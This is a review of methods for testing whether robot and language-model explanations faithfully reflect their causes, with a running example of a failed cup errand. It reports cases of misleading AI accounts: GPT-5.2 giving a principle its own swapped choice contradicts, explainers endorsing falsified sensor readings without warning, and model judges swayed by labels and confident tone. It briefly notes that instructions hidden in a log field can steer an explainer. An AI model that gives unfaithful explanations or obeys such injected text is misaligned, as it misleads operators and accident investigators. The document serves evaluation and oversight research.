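Another way to measure the influence of text is to interrupt it. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use this approach in *Fast ECoT*, where ECoT stands for embodied chain of thought, a design in which a robot writes out its task, plan, next movement and visible objects before every action. They let the policy write only the first i parts of its reasoning and then force it to act. The score is

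AF<sub>i</sub> = ‖A<sub>i</sub> − A‖<sub>1</sub>

where A is the action after the full text and A<sub>i</sub> is the action after the shortened one. The bars mean that one subtracts the two actions number by number, ignores the signs and adds up the results. Suppose the full text leads to a movement of (3, 0, −1) centimetres and the shortened text to (2, 0, 1). The score is then 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. A high score means that the missing text would have changed the action.

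The score was notably low when the policy wrote no reasoning, so on average the policy chose almost the same action with or without the full text. Duan and colleagues suggest this is because its developers built it from OpenVLA, a policy that had learned to act without reasoning.

However, an average can hide the moments when the text affects the robot's actions. While an arm moves towards a banana, hundreds of consecutive actions may be the same with or without text, and the text may matter only when the arm has to choose between two objects. A high score can also mislead, because any change counts as dependence on the reasoning, so ORION's response to a string of "depicts" would raise its score.

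The main purpose of *Fast ECoT* is to speed up a policy that took about 5 seconds to produce each action. Most of the text barely changes from one moment to the next (on average, only 8.4% of the written plan did), so the faster version reuses old text and updates it in the background. In simulation, this cut the delay to 0.7 seconds, while average success rose from 70.3% to 77.5%. But the measured dependence of the actions on the text generally fell, probably because the action no longer waits for the latest text. A log from such a robot should therefore pair each action with the text that was in the network's input at that moment, which may not be the newest text.

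Some developers may give up written reasoning to gain speed and precision. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, argue that language is too coarse for controlling movement, since one written step can cover many chunks of action. Their policy reasons in lists of numbers that it never turns into words. On two real robots, it completed 26% and 40% more subtasks than π0.5, a widely used VLA. If developers adopt such designs for their performance, there will be less written reasoning to check.

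### Looking inside the network

Instead of reading a policy's text, engineers can examine its *activations*, the numbers its layers compute while it runs. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) present what they describe as the first framework for controlling VLAs through their activations. They found internal units that they could connect with concepts, and fixed the values of those units while the robot worked. This changed how fast the arm moved and how high it lifted, both in simulation and on a real robot.

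Such experiments show causation, because changing an internal value changes the movement. But they concern how the robot moves more than which goal it chooses. Holding a value fixed can also make the robot fail at its task. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that a constant intervention raised the arm but did not achieve a high success rate, and proposes adjusting the intervention continuously.

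In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) recorded π0.5's activations while it carried out one task. They then gave it a different scene and instruction, and overwrote the activations in two layers of its action expert with the recorded ones at every step. In 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, the arm followed the path of the recorded task. In tests on a real arm, they moved the original object 10 to 15 centimetres from its place. In all 50 attempts, the arm repeated the recorded motions and closed on the wrong block or on empty air.

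Grant and colleagues conclude that the activations represent a movement towards fixed coordinates rather than a concept such as "pick up the cup". The replay alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two layers are late in the network and overwriting them leaves the new scene little chance to affect the movement. The effect was also much weaker in two other models, at 52% and 57%.

But policies make similar errors when nobody has altered their activations. Grant and colleagues describe a policy that puts a can of soup into a basket on command, but put it down outside the basket when they moved the basket five centimetres to the left. When they gave policies no instruction, one of them, OpenVLA-OFT, still succeeded 96% of the time on tasks where the scene makes the goal obvious, but only 12% of the time on tasks where it doesn't. This fits the results for DeepThinkVLA, in which words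 mattered mainly when the picture didn't make the goal clear.

The researchers could recover the instruction from the activations of every VLA they studied, even those that mostly ignored it. Finding information inside a network therefore doesn't prove that the network used it.

A description of the activations can also be nearly complete and still leave out information the policy needs to act. Grant and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that break activations down into features people can interpret, and found 79 concepts related to motion, objects and space. One autoencoder for π0.5 reproduced more than 95% of the variation in the policy's activations. But when the researchers ran the policy on these reproductions, its success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. The autoencoder had averaged over the steps of the movement, and so lost the difference between approaching an object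 and handling it.

Activation studies can thus reveal reasons that a policy is unlikely to write down. If the policy with the soup had produced a chain of thought, it would probably have described placing the soup in the basket. That would have been right about the task, but a faithful explanation might be that the arm went to where the basket had stood during training.

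## How can the faithfulness of a robot's explanation be tested?

Grant and colleagues discovered what the soup policy was aiming for by moving the basket five centimetres, rather than by reading the policy's text output. The stronger tests of an explanation similarly change one thing and check whether the robot, or the explanation, responds as it should. The easiest test only compares the explanation with the log. It catches many false statements, but it can't establish what caused the behaviour.

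### Checking each claim against the log

The tester first splits the explanation into claims short enough to check one at a time. For example, the explanation might be this answer to the question about the cup: "I set off for the kitchen, a person blocked me, I replanned three times, my battery was low, so I stopped."

| Claim | Log entry | Result |
|---|---|---|
| I set off for the kitchen | kitchen goal accepted | Supported |
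| A person blocked me | lidar obstacle at 0.6 m | Goes beyond the log |
| I replanned three times | three replanning attempts failed | Supported |
| My battery was low | battery 78% | Contradicted |
| I stopped | navigation aborted | Supported |

The log supports three of the five claims, so the score is 3/5 = 0.6. The contradicted claim should be counted separately from the unsupported one, because the robot might have met a person but its battery was certainly not low.

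An answer can get a perfect score of 1 on this measure by containing very little, as "I stopped" does. The tester therefore also lists the facts that a good answer needs, preferably before reading any answers. In the cup example, these are the accepted goal, the obstacle, the failed replanning and the abort. The answer above gives three of the four (0.75) and misses the obstacle because it described a laser reading as a person.

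Both scores involve some judgement. A lenient scorer might accept "a person" as a kind of obstacle and give 4/4. A strict scorer might decide that "I set off" also goes beyond the log, because a robot can accept a goal and never move. Written rules and a second scorer help make the scoring more consistent.

Explanations are also easier to test if the log separates readings from conclusions. *Skeptic* (2026) describes a log for robot programs in which each entry has a tag. One tag marks the robot's own readings and the results of its commands, another marks depth images, and a third marks diagnoses inferred from those images. With these tags, a scorer could accept "my lidar returned a reading at 0.6 metres" as a measurement and treat "obstacle" as an inference. The log includes only objects that the program has already searched for, so if the program never searched for people, the lack of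 a person in the log is little evidence that no one was there.

An explanation can get a perfect score and still give the wrong cause. For example, a robot might say, "I accepted the kitchen goal, my lidar registered an obstacle, three attempts to replan failed, and I aborted because my battery was at 78%." All five facts match the log and the answer includes all four needed facts, so it scores 1 on both measures. But the battery had nothing to do with the abort. A careful scorer could count the "because" as a sixth claim, but no log entry would confirm or refute it.

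### Planting a fault

Testers can check whether an explanation gives the right cause by planting the fault themselves. *HEXAR* is a good example of how to do this on a real robot, because the researchers wrote down each root cause in advance and replayed the same rosbags for every method. They also set the language models' temperature to 0, which makes a model always choose the most probable next word and removes most of the random variation.

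Like them, testers should score the root cause and any false statements separately. But a single yes-or-no score for the root cause may be too coarse. *Recover, Don't Just Continue* (2026) describes a benchmark that divides a cause into the thing that failed, its physical relation to other things, and the observable outcome. An answer must match the reference on all three. An answer that the cup robot had bumped into an obstacle would name the right kind of thing but give the wrong relation, because the robot stopped short of the obstacle. The benchmark also sets aside its test runs before generating faults from them. Without this step, an explainer trained on logs might recognise the start of a run.

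Testers also have to confirm that the planted fault caused the failure. *Alpha* (2026) plants faults in a simulated robot arm's perception, movement and commands, and runs each one with both a language-model planner and a conventional scripted controller. If both fail, the disturbance may have made the task impossible for any controller. If only the language model fails, the weakness is somewhere in its part of the system. In that study, the problem was in converting the model's text into structured commands, not in the model's spatial reasoning. *Alpha* tests planners rather than explanations, but a similar control is useful for testing explanations. If the cup robot also fails without the planted obstacle, then "there was an obstacle" is the wrong reference answer for judging its explanation.

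An explainer with no log could also often be right by guessing that an obstacle stopped the robot, because obstacles are such a common cause. Testers can measure how often guessing works by asking the same questions with an empty log. They can also include causes that few people would guess, such as the HEXAR situation in which somebody had left the joystick controller on, which overrides autonomous navigation.

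Testers must also decide how far back an explanation should trace the cause. If a tester shortens the time limit for speech and the robot breaks off in mid-sentence, "the sentence exceeded the time limit" and "somebody lowered the time limit" are both true. An engineer would want the second, but the log may support only the first. Testers should specify in the answer key which one counts before anyone sees the explanations.

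Planted faults provide the best evidence that an explainer can find causes, but only for the kinds of fault the testers thought of. Counting related explanations separately can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. HEXAR's 180 explanations per method came from 20 situations, with nine closely related explanations for each. The statistical tests appear to treat all 180 as independent, which probably overstates the certainty of the results.

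### Changing the log

An explainer may name a planted fault by guessing rather than by using the log. A crude check is to give it an empty log and see whether it still names the fault. Changing one log entry at a time is more informative because it can show which entries the explanation depends on.

The idea comes from work on language models. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023) inserts words into a model's input. If the model's answer changes and its explanation doesn't mention the inserted words, the explanation counts as unfaithful. Up to 59% of cases failed this test. A second test in the paper builds a new input from the reasons in the explanation and checks whether the model still gives the same answer.

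Where the tester makes the change determines what the test measures. Editing the log after the errand can change only the explanation, so it tests whether the explanation depends on the record. To test what caused the robot's behaviour, the tester can change a reading before it reaches the navigation software and run the errand again, since the behaviour can then change too.

No published robot study seems to have edited individual log entries and then checked whether the explanation changed as it should, although one may exist under another name. The nearest relatives are Raval and colleagues' corrupted demand readings and Suntharamoorthy and colleagues' disguised version of Lunar Lander. A test for the cup errand would be easy to set up:

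| Change to the log | What the explanation should do |
|---|---|
| Obstacle at 0.6 m becomes 1.4 m | Give the new distance, if it gives one |
| Battery 78% becomes 12% | Still not blame the battery, because the navigation software doesn't use it |
| Remove the obstacle entry | Report the failed replanning and state that the log doesn't give the reason |
| Swap in the log of the morning's successful errand | Answer that the robot did bring the cup |
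| "Navigation aborted" becomes "navigation cancelled after failure" | Keep the same content |
| No change, new run of the explainer | Keep the same content |

The battery edit is probably the most revealing. A battery level of 12% is a very plausible reason for a robot to turn back, but an explainer that gives this reason is citing a real log entry as a false cause. The tester knows the cause is false only because the navigation code doesn't read the battery level.

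The last two rows are controls. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) uses a similar control for edited pictures. The researchers told their image editor to preserve the content, then compared the copy with the original. In one example, the comparison marked a blue curtain as different, although nobody had asked to change it. Editing a log by hand can also introduce accidental changes, such as a missing time stamp, so the unedited version should go through the same editing program.

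Some results will be hard to interpret. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) notes that an edit can shift a model's focus to another part of the input, so a changed answer may not be based on the edit. Log entries also depend on one another. If the tester removes the obstacle from the log but leaves three failed replanning attempts, the explainer may reasonably infer that "something probably blocked the route", but it could not have got "there was an obstacle at 0.6 metres" from the edited log.

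For changes made before a new run, the result can be a single score. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, record two things for each change: whether it influenced the decision (I) and whether the explanation mentions it (M). The score is the correlation between them:

φ = Corr(I, M)

Suppose a team makes 20 changes to a robot's inputs, of which 8 alter its behaviour. The explanations mention 6 of those 8, and also mention 3 of the 12 changes that made no difference. Then

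φ = (6 × 9 − 3 × 2) / √(9 × 11 × 8 × 12) = 0.49

An explainer that mentions every change includes all 8 influential ones but scores zero, because its mentions don't vary with influence. (The formula is undefined in this case, and Cheah and colleagues count it as zero.) This scoring fixes a weakness of the word-insertion test, which counts only changes that altered the answer and so favours explanations that mention everything. It would also penalise the long lists of reasons that easily passed Love and colleagues' target-recovery test.

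Cheah and colleagues also used agreement between influence and mention as a reward in training. This raised the score of two small models from near zero to as much as 0.66 on familiar kinds of question. But training on inserted random words made the models little better at disclosing a user's stated opinion, and one of the two showed no measurable improvement. An explainer trained this way may therefore score well only on changes like those in its training.

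### Predicting what the robot will do next

People often want an explanation so that they can predict what a robot will do. If the cup robot stopped because of the obstacle reading, moving whatever caused the reading should help, and charging the battery shouldn't. A tester can give someone the explanation, describe a new situation, and ask what the robot will do.

In February 2026, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* applied this test to 18 language models. Each model answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer to a similar question that differed in at most two details, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the *normalised simulatability gain*:

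NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30% of the possible improvement. Over 7,000 pairs of questions, the models' gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5% of the possible improvement. Explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

Some explanations were worse than these averages suggest. GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue and kill four men or making it swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of "not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. Chance variation in the models' answers may explain some of these errors, but the researchers'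 repeated runs of two models suggest that most unfaithfulness had other causes.

For one comparison, the study's researchers replaced each model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. Averaged by model family, the gain in prediction was 30.2% to 35.9% with a model's own explanations and 28.0% to 33.2% with the other model's. The small difference suggests that models have some knowledge of their own decisions, but an outsider who doesn't know how a decision came about can write an explanation that is almost as useful for prediction. A language model that explains a robot's planner is in the same position as that outsider, so it could do well on this test by inferring sensible rules from the situation.

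Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found something similar. Explanations helped both people and language models predict a model's answers, but justifications written after the answer helped slightly more than reasoning written before it. The gain also depended on who was predicting. It averaged about 0.31 for a weaker language model and 0.15 for a stronger one, which could already predict many answers without help. (To make the task clear, Hong and Roth called the language model a "robot" when they instructed the human participants, but the study involved no robot.)

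Explanations don't always help people predict what a model will do. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could alter examples and watch the model's predictions and explanations change. They were still only slightly better than chance at predicting the model's answers to new examples, with or without the explanations.

Language models used in place of people may also ignore the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict the answers of text classifiers, such as one that determines a person's profession from a biography. On several datasets, the models agreed with the classifier more than 70% of the time when they had only the list of possible answers, probably because they solved the task themselves. For one set of medical professions, the models got the same average score with a misleading description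 of what the classifier associated with dentists ("Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor") as with a sensible one ("D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth").

The researchers then hid the names of the professions behind labels such as "Class_0". The best explanation under these conditions revealed which profession each label stood for but nothing about how the classifier worked. Poché and colleagues used predictors with at most 15 billion parameters and no written reasoning, so better models may use explanations more. Still, they are right to recommend including many cases in which the system makes mistakes, using several predictors, and adding a baseline that only leaks the answer.

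*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* did not test robots. Its models made one yes-or-no decision about a short description, whereas a robot makes a long series of decisions that affect what it senses next. A robotics team could adapt the test by asking about single outcomes, such as whether the robot will reach the kitchen, and choosing cases where common sense gives the wrong answer. For example, most people would expect a robot with a 12% battery and a clear path to turn back, but someone who knows that the navigation software doesn't use the battery level would predict that it keeps going.

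The team should also repeat each new case several times. If the robot reaches the kitchen in 8 out of 10 identical runs, predictions of whether it will get there on a given run can't be more than 80% accurate on average, even with a perfect explanation.

### Similarity scores, ratings and model judges

Many studies use cheaper measures, which are useful for some purposes but provide little evidence of faithfulness. The cheapest is to compare the explanation with a reference text. Suppose the reference is "The robot stopped because the lidar registered an obstacle." These are the cosine similarities between its word counts and those of two other sentences:

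| Explanation | Similarity | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| "The robot stopped because the lidar registered no obstacle." | 0.91 | No |
| "Its laser sensor detected something ahead, so it gave up." | 0 | Yes |

Word counts have the same weakness here as in Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues' ontology study. Comparing vectors from an embedding model would give the second sentence a much higher score, but one wrong word may barely change the vectors either. The same event may also have several good explanations, so scoring against a single reference penalises correct answers that differ from it.

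User ratings measure whether people like or understand an explanation. In *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (2022), participants clearly preferred explanations based on the robot's probability of success to technical ones based on Q-values, the scores a learning robot assigns to its possible actions. A subgroup of experts rated both kinds about equally well. These ratings can help in choosing how to word an explanation, but participants who see only the robot's actions can't tell whether the stated probability is right.

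Researchers increasingly use language models as judges. A model can be a decent judge when it only has to check whether a log entry supports a claim, but it is less reliable at choosing the better of two explanations, partly because it can produce a plausible justification for whichever one it picks.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested five small open models as judges of paired summaries. In most of the tests, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither deserved to win. When asked for a direct verdict, the judges almost never declared a tie. The researchers also attached false labels attributing one summary to a language model and the other to an older program, then revealed the true labels. The judges changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases, although the summaries were the same.

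Style also influenced the reasons that the judges gave. When the researchers padded a summary with redundant text, 30% to 55% of the explanations reflected the padding, for example by treating length as detail. When they made the tone more confident, 48% to 67% of the explanations reflected the tone. A list of criteria such as accuracy and completeness made these effects stronger.

Making the judge collect its evidence first did help. The judge had to write notes with quotations for each criterion, score the summaries using only those notes, and then give a verdict. The rate of verdict changes after the labels were revealed fell to between 5% and 22%, and 15% to 26% of explanations were in line with the padding or the confident tone.

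The study by Tapwal and colleagues covers only summaries and small models, and it includes no confidence intervals. One of its results is also doubtful. They report that explanations changed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1 even when the verdict stayed the same. By their formula, this would mean the vectors of the old and new explanations pointed in largely opposite directions, which seems implausible for two comments on the same summaries.

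A judge that rewards a confident tone may still prefer the invented answer about the cup, "a person blocked me", to the careful one, "my lidar registered an obstacle", which claims less. Tapwal and colleagues cite earlier work in which language-model judges marked down expressions of uncertainty but people did not. A judge of robot explanations should therefore quote the relevant log line for every claim before it gives any score.

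When a language model is used as a judge, people should check a sample of its decisions, and its labels should be reported separately from the human ones. Besch and colleagues added a language model's labels to those of one researcher, because the researcher's labels alone might have been biased, and reported the average of the two as accuracy. They describe the agreement between the labels as satisfactory, but an average of 80% could mean that both gave 80%, or that one gave 95% and the other 65%.

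### Do these tests suit self-explanations?

Some researchers doubt that faithfulness tests work for language models at all. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, make this argument about *self-explanations*, in which a model justifies its own output. They start from three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified behind most tests:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
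- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that language models violate all of these. The same model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a single run is weak evidence. A missing comma can change an answer, so it is unclear which inputs count as similar. A model can ignore its input and answer from general knowledge. For example, it can still name the sentiment of a text after all the words that express it have been removed. Asking a model to explain a decision can also change the decision.

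This argument is strong when one model both decides and explains. But in a conventional robot, the navigation software decides and the language model only explains, which makes most of the difficulties easier to handle.

Because the navigation software doesn't use the prompt, asking for an explanation or rewording the question can't change why the robot stopped. The tester can therefore vary the prompt while the correct answer stays the same. If removing a comma changes the explanation, the explainer has a fault that the tester can measure. Random variation can also reveal faults, since ten explanations of one recording can't all be right if they give four different causes.

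General knowledge is also less of a confound. Navigation software is not trained on text saying that robots turn back when their batteries run low. If the explanation gives a low battery as the reason regardless of what the log contains, that knowledge must have come from the explainer, and the battery edit in the cup test would reveal this.

The assumption of independence is still a problem because the tester sometimes has to change two conditions together, as with the robot that couldn't serve tea. Real robots also don't always behave exactly the same way under the same conditions, and simulation and repeated runs only partly solve this.

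The objection applies fully to a vision-language-action model that writes its own reasoning, or to a robot whose language model both plans and explains. To test these systems, the tester needs to change the written reasoning or the network's internal values, and use a harmless change as a control.

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that researchers also test whether explanations help people act well. In their view, explanations must still be faithful, because nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one. They also warn that a language model can distort a correct technical explanation when putting it into words, and they recommend a verification step. For robots, that step can be the claim-by-claim check described at the start of this section.

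### A test protocol

A robotics team could combine these tests as follows. The numbers are reasonable starting points, not established standards.

1. **Write the answer key.** Choose at least 20 faults across the robot's components, including some that few people would guess, and add a few normal runs. For each, write down the root cause, how far back it should go, and the facts that a good answer needs. Keep the key from whoever writes the explainer's prompts.
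2. **Record the runs.** Run each task three times with the fault and three times without it. Drop any fault that doesn't reliably change the behaviour. Save the controller's inputs as well as its log, so that it can run again on altered inputs.
3. **Collect explanations.** Ask three differently worded questions about each recording, one of them with a false premise. Repeat each question five times at the explainer's normal settings, then ask it again with an empty log.
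4. **Score the claims.** Have two people who didn't build the explainer mark each claim as supported, beyond the log or contradicted, without knowing which version produced it. Record separately whether the explanation names the root cause. If a language model helps, require a quoted log line for each claim and have people check a sample.
5. **Edit the logs.** For each fault, change the entry that records the cause, change a tempting but irrelevant entry, remove one entry, and make one harmless edit. Check whether the explanation changes only where it should.
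6. **Test the stated cause.** Change the value that the explanation blames and run the controller again, in simulation where a real run would be unsafe. If the behaviour stays the same, look for a second sufficient cause before rejecting the explanation.
7. **Test predictions.** Ask people who haven't seen the code what the robot will do in new cases, with and without the explanation. Include cases where common sense gives the wrong answer.
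8. **Ask users for ratings last.** Use them to choose between wordings that have already passed the other tests.
9. **Report results by fault.** Publish each score separately and count faults, not explanations, as the sample. If the explainer names the root cause for all 20 faults, its true rate of misses on similar faults could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Bringing that limit below 5% takes about 60 faults without a miss.

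## What if the record itself is wrong or incomplete?

Checking each claim against the log can't catch errors in the log itself, so a grounded explanation repeats them. On the failed cup errand, "There was an obstacle in the way" matches the log, but the person may go looking for something to move and find only a glass door. Grounding may even make the error more convincing, because an answer that includes a log line and a distance of 0.6 metres looks better supported than a guess.

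### Ten hours of false readings

Raval and colleagues tested what language models do with a corrupted record in the same audit in which the models justified an agent's wrong actions. The agent estimates electricity demand from hourly readings. The researchers added 600 megawatts to ten consecutive readings to imitate an attacker who controls a meter or its connection, but not the agent or the language model. They chose a shift somewhat larger than the agent's average error of 403 megawatts, but small enough that an attacker might hope to escape notice.

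The agent weighs each new reading against its prediction, so the false readings only partly changed its estimate. The estimate drifted upwards and by the tenth hour was 490 megawatts higher than it would have been without them. The estimate recovered within three hours of the last false reading.

GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini each wrote an explanation for every one of the ten hours. Raval and colleagues counted an explanation as a warning if it pointed out a discrepancy, called the reading suspicious or recommended a check. None of the 30 did. (They also defined a looser standard, under which any doubt about the reading would count, but did not report results for it.)

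In the tenth hour, the agent received a demand reading of 52,780 megawatts when the true figure was 52,180. GPT-4o explained that demand was "edging above the 52,300 MW forecast" and that the agent had raised generation to close the gap. The false reading had put demand above the forecast when it was actually 120 megawatts below.

It's hard to tell from this result how much the models were at fault, because Raval and colleagues tried only one size of error and did not run a simple anomaly detector on the same readings. A detector would have helped show whether the models missed an obvious shift or one that may have been too small for anyone to notice. The prompt also did not ask for anomalies. It covered only one hour at a time, and within a single hour an error of 600 megawatts is close to the agent's usual error. The result is still good evidence that nothing in this set-up would have alerted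 an operator.

The researchers propose three remedies, none of which they tested:

- **A second source.** The model also receives an independent estimate of demand, for example from the grid operator, with a request to report any divergence.
- **A window of past states.** The model sees several hours at once, so an unusual pattern might stand out.
- **An explicit check.** The prompt asks whether the reading is consistent with the previous estimate and recent readings.

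The second source looks the most promising, because the other two compare the faulty sensor mainly with its own history. From the seventh hour on, a seven-hour window would contain only false readings, although the estimate's steady lag behind them might still be visible. For a robot, the second source could be another sensor. If the cup robot's camera had detected no obstacle in the corridor, the explanation could include both facts: "My lidar registered an obstacle 0.6 metres ahead, but my camera didn't detect one." This gives the person a reason to go and look, though it doesn't settle which sensor was right, and cameras also have trouble with glass.

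It also seems better to have a program compare the numbers and write any disagreement into the log than to rely on a language model to notice it. *ROS Help Desk* has a monitor of this kind for missing or corrupted sensor data. Text in the record needs separate protection, because Raval and colleagues found that instructions hidden in a recorded field, such as the name of a data source, can steer the explainer.

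### Gaps in the record

A log can also mislead when it is incomplete. Programmers may never have written code to record an event, and even a recorder designed for investigations takes only samples. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022), a draft standard for such recorders, suggests storing movements and short-range sensor readings every two seconds and a camera picture every ten. A robot moving at half a metre per second travels one metre between sensor records and five metres between pictures. Somebody could step in front of it and leave without appearing in either kind of record.

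Older records may also be gone. At the suggested rates, a robot writes about 52,000 records a day, including 8,640 pictures. The draft fixes the number of records, and once the memory is full, each new one overwrites the oldest. (Systems that summarise or delete a robot's memories to save space lose details in a similar way.)

A less obvious problem is that timestamps can come from clocks that disagree. The draft requires every record to contain both the robot's time and the recorder's, in case they differ. In a recording published by Fernández-Becerra and colleagues, one message is timestamped at about 28 seconds and another at 1,701,354,686 seconds. The first time apparently comes from the simulator's clock, and the second counts from 1970. Their software puts both events on the 1970-based clock before they reach a language model.

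A clock error of two seconds is harder to notice than one of more than 50 years. If the clock for the cup robot's lidar ran slightly fast, the log could place the obstacle after the replanning attempts that it caused. An explainer that relies on the order of events would then rule out the right cause. Even the draft standard's sample log gives a "Run" command exactly the same time as the "Halt" command before it, although the neighbouring records are about 11 seconds later. This is presumably a typing error, but sorting the records by time would not show which command came last.

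An explainer should distinguish between these gaps, because "I have no record of an obstacle" can mean several things:

| Situation | What a program can check | A suitable answer |
|---|---|---|
| The robot never records this kind of event | The list of recorded topics | "I don't keep a record of who is near me." |
| Recording stopped for a while | The time between entries, compared with the usual rate | "My log is empty from 14:02 to 14:05, so I can't tell why I stopped." |
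| Newer records replaced the old ones | The date of the oldest record | "My records start on 1 March, after that errand." |
| The clocks disagree | Two time stamps for the same event | "I can't tell whether the obstacle or the failed attempt came first." |
| The log is complete and has no such entry | Entries at the usual rate throughout | "I registered no obstacle on that errand." |

A program should make these checks, because a language model's prompt often contains only the log lines that a search has selected. An entry missing from the prompt may still be in the log. The draft standard makes one check easy, since it has a record that holds the dates and times of the oldest and newest entries.

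There is little evidence on how well current systems report gaps. Fernández-Becerra and colleagues instruct the model to tell the user if the supplied context doesn't contain the answer, but they describe no test in which they removed records. The closest they came was a question about why the robot had changed its route, which they also asked about a run without obstacles, where it presumably had not. The model may have handled this question well, since its answers about routes were mostly correct in every scenario, but rejecting a false premise when the log is complete is easier than recognising that records are missing.

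The evidence for other systems consists only of single cases, such as the answers in which HEXAR's navigation explainer and ARMAR-7 reported missing information. These systems can evidently report a gap, but nobody knows how often they do. Researchers could measure this directly by deleting known entries from a log and repeating the questions, as in the log-editing test for the cup robot.

### A flight recorder for robots

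Most robot logs exist to help developers find bugs. In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) instead proposed a record for investigating accidents. They argued that every robot should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder to continuously store sensor data and relevant internal state. In their view, investigators need such a record to find out how and why a robot caused an accident, and so establish who is responsible.

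*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) applies the idea to robots with a separate program for judging whether an action is ethical. If the recorder stored that program's internal states from the moments before an accident, an investigator could discover "exactly why" the robot made a wrong decision. That seems right for a program with readable rules, if its inputs were correct. It is too optimistic for a neural policy, because an engineer can't simply read the stored values.

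The 2022 draft standard sets out what the recorder could store:

- sensor readings, camera pictures and sound clips
- the movements that the robot's software requested and those that the motors carried out
- commands from users and the robot's replies
- a code for each decision, with an optional reason in words

All of these are optional except the time stamps, record size and checksum. A recorder could therefore meet the draft's data requirements without storing any decisions. This makes the standard easy to adopt for simple robots, but investigators would need a stricter version to find out why a robot acted.

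One sample record lists a left turn, the reason "obstacle detected", and the readings from eight infrared sensors. Storing the readings with the reason lets someone later check one against the other. At the glass door, the same recorder would have stored "obstacle detected" as the reason, accurately recording the robot's false belief. A camera picture taken within ten seconds might have shown the door.

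The black box is also meant to be passive, so data flow from the robot into it but never back. Winfield and colleagues suggest it could help a robot answer "Why did you just do that?", but note that a robot whose control system reads its own black box would break this rule. A language model that runs separately and only reads a copy of the record should not break it, as long as the model's answers don't feed into the robot's decisions.

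Investigators can use witness testimony as well as the black box. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) staged an accident with volunteers, one of whom wore a powered exoskeleton. Other volunteers acted as investigators. They interviewed the injured person and the witnesses, then used the testimony and the black box's data together to work out what had happened and why. Witnesses can be wrong too, but they are unlikely to make the same mistake as a sensor. On the cup errand, someone who had walked down the corridor could have corrected the log.

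### Proving that nobody changed the log

After an accident, a manufacturer or operator may have reason to alter the record. The 2022 draft gives each record a checksum, a short number computed from the record's contents. The checksum reveals accidental damage but protects only weakly against deliberate changes, because anyone who edits a record can compute a new checksum to match.

Fernández-Becerra and colleagues built a stronger protection and combined it with a language model that explains the log. Their recorder uses a *cryptographic hash*, a function that turns any message into a number of fixed length. In practice, nobody can find a second message that gives the same number. The recorder links the hashes in a chain:

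h<sub>i</sub> = hash(h<sub>i−1</sub> ‖ m<sub>i</sub>)

Here m<sub>i</sub> is the current message, h<sub>i−1</sub> is the previous hash, and ‖ means joining the two end to end. The chain starts from 32 random bytes. If someone later changes a message, its hash and every hash after it change.

The recorder stores the messages in an ordinary rosbag and sends only the hashes to a blockchain, a ledger that is copied across many computers and is very hard to alter. To check a recording, an auditor recomputes the chain of hashes from the rosbag and compares the last hash with the one on the blockchain.

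Hashing every message would slow the robot down, so the recorder includes only some of them in the chain. The researchers compared several intervals over 108 simulated runs, some without hashing. With one hash for every 100 messages, the rosbag lost less than 5% of the messages it would otherwise have stored. One hash for every 10 gives more protection against changes, but losses could then exceed 30% on topics that carry about 100 messages a second or more.

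Only the chosen messages are hashed, so someone could alter the ones in between without breaking the chain. One version sets the interval for each topic according to how often it carries messages. By the researchers' figures, this version protects every status message about a navigation goal but only one in ten of the text messages on /rosout. The cup robot's obstacle entry could easily be unprotected. Fernández-Becerra and colleagues therefore go too far in claiming that their explanations are always based on data nobody has manipulated.

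They tested the explanations on a robot that had to visit three places in a simulated hospital:

1. Nothing blocked the way.
2. An obstacle forced the robot to take a detour to the second place.
3. The same detour was necessary, and another obstacle blocked the only door to the first place, so the robot had to give up on it.

A program first turned the recorded messages into short sentences, such as one reporting that navigation to goal 1 had started. Llama 2, a small model from 2023, then answered 16 questions six times for each scenario, and GPT-4 compared the 288 answers with reference answers. Most of Llama 2's answers were correct. It had the most trouble with how the errand ended in the third scenario, where it sometimes missed that a journey that began normally had been aborted. The researchers suspect that the search retrieved the wrong passage. When asked broadly what had happened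 in this scenario, the model gave correct answers less than 65% of the time at first, and around 75% of the time or more with a more detailed prompt.

Seventeen people also rated 48 of the explanations and gave mostly high marks. Their ratings of the wrong explanations varied widely, so some raters evidently found them useful anyway.

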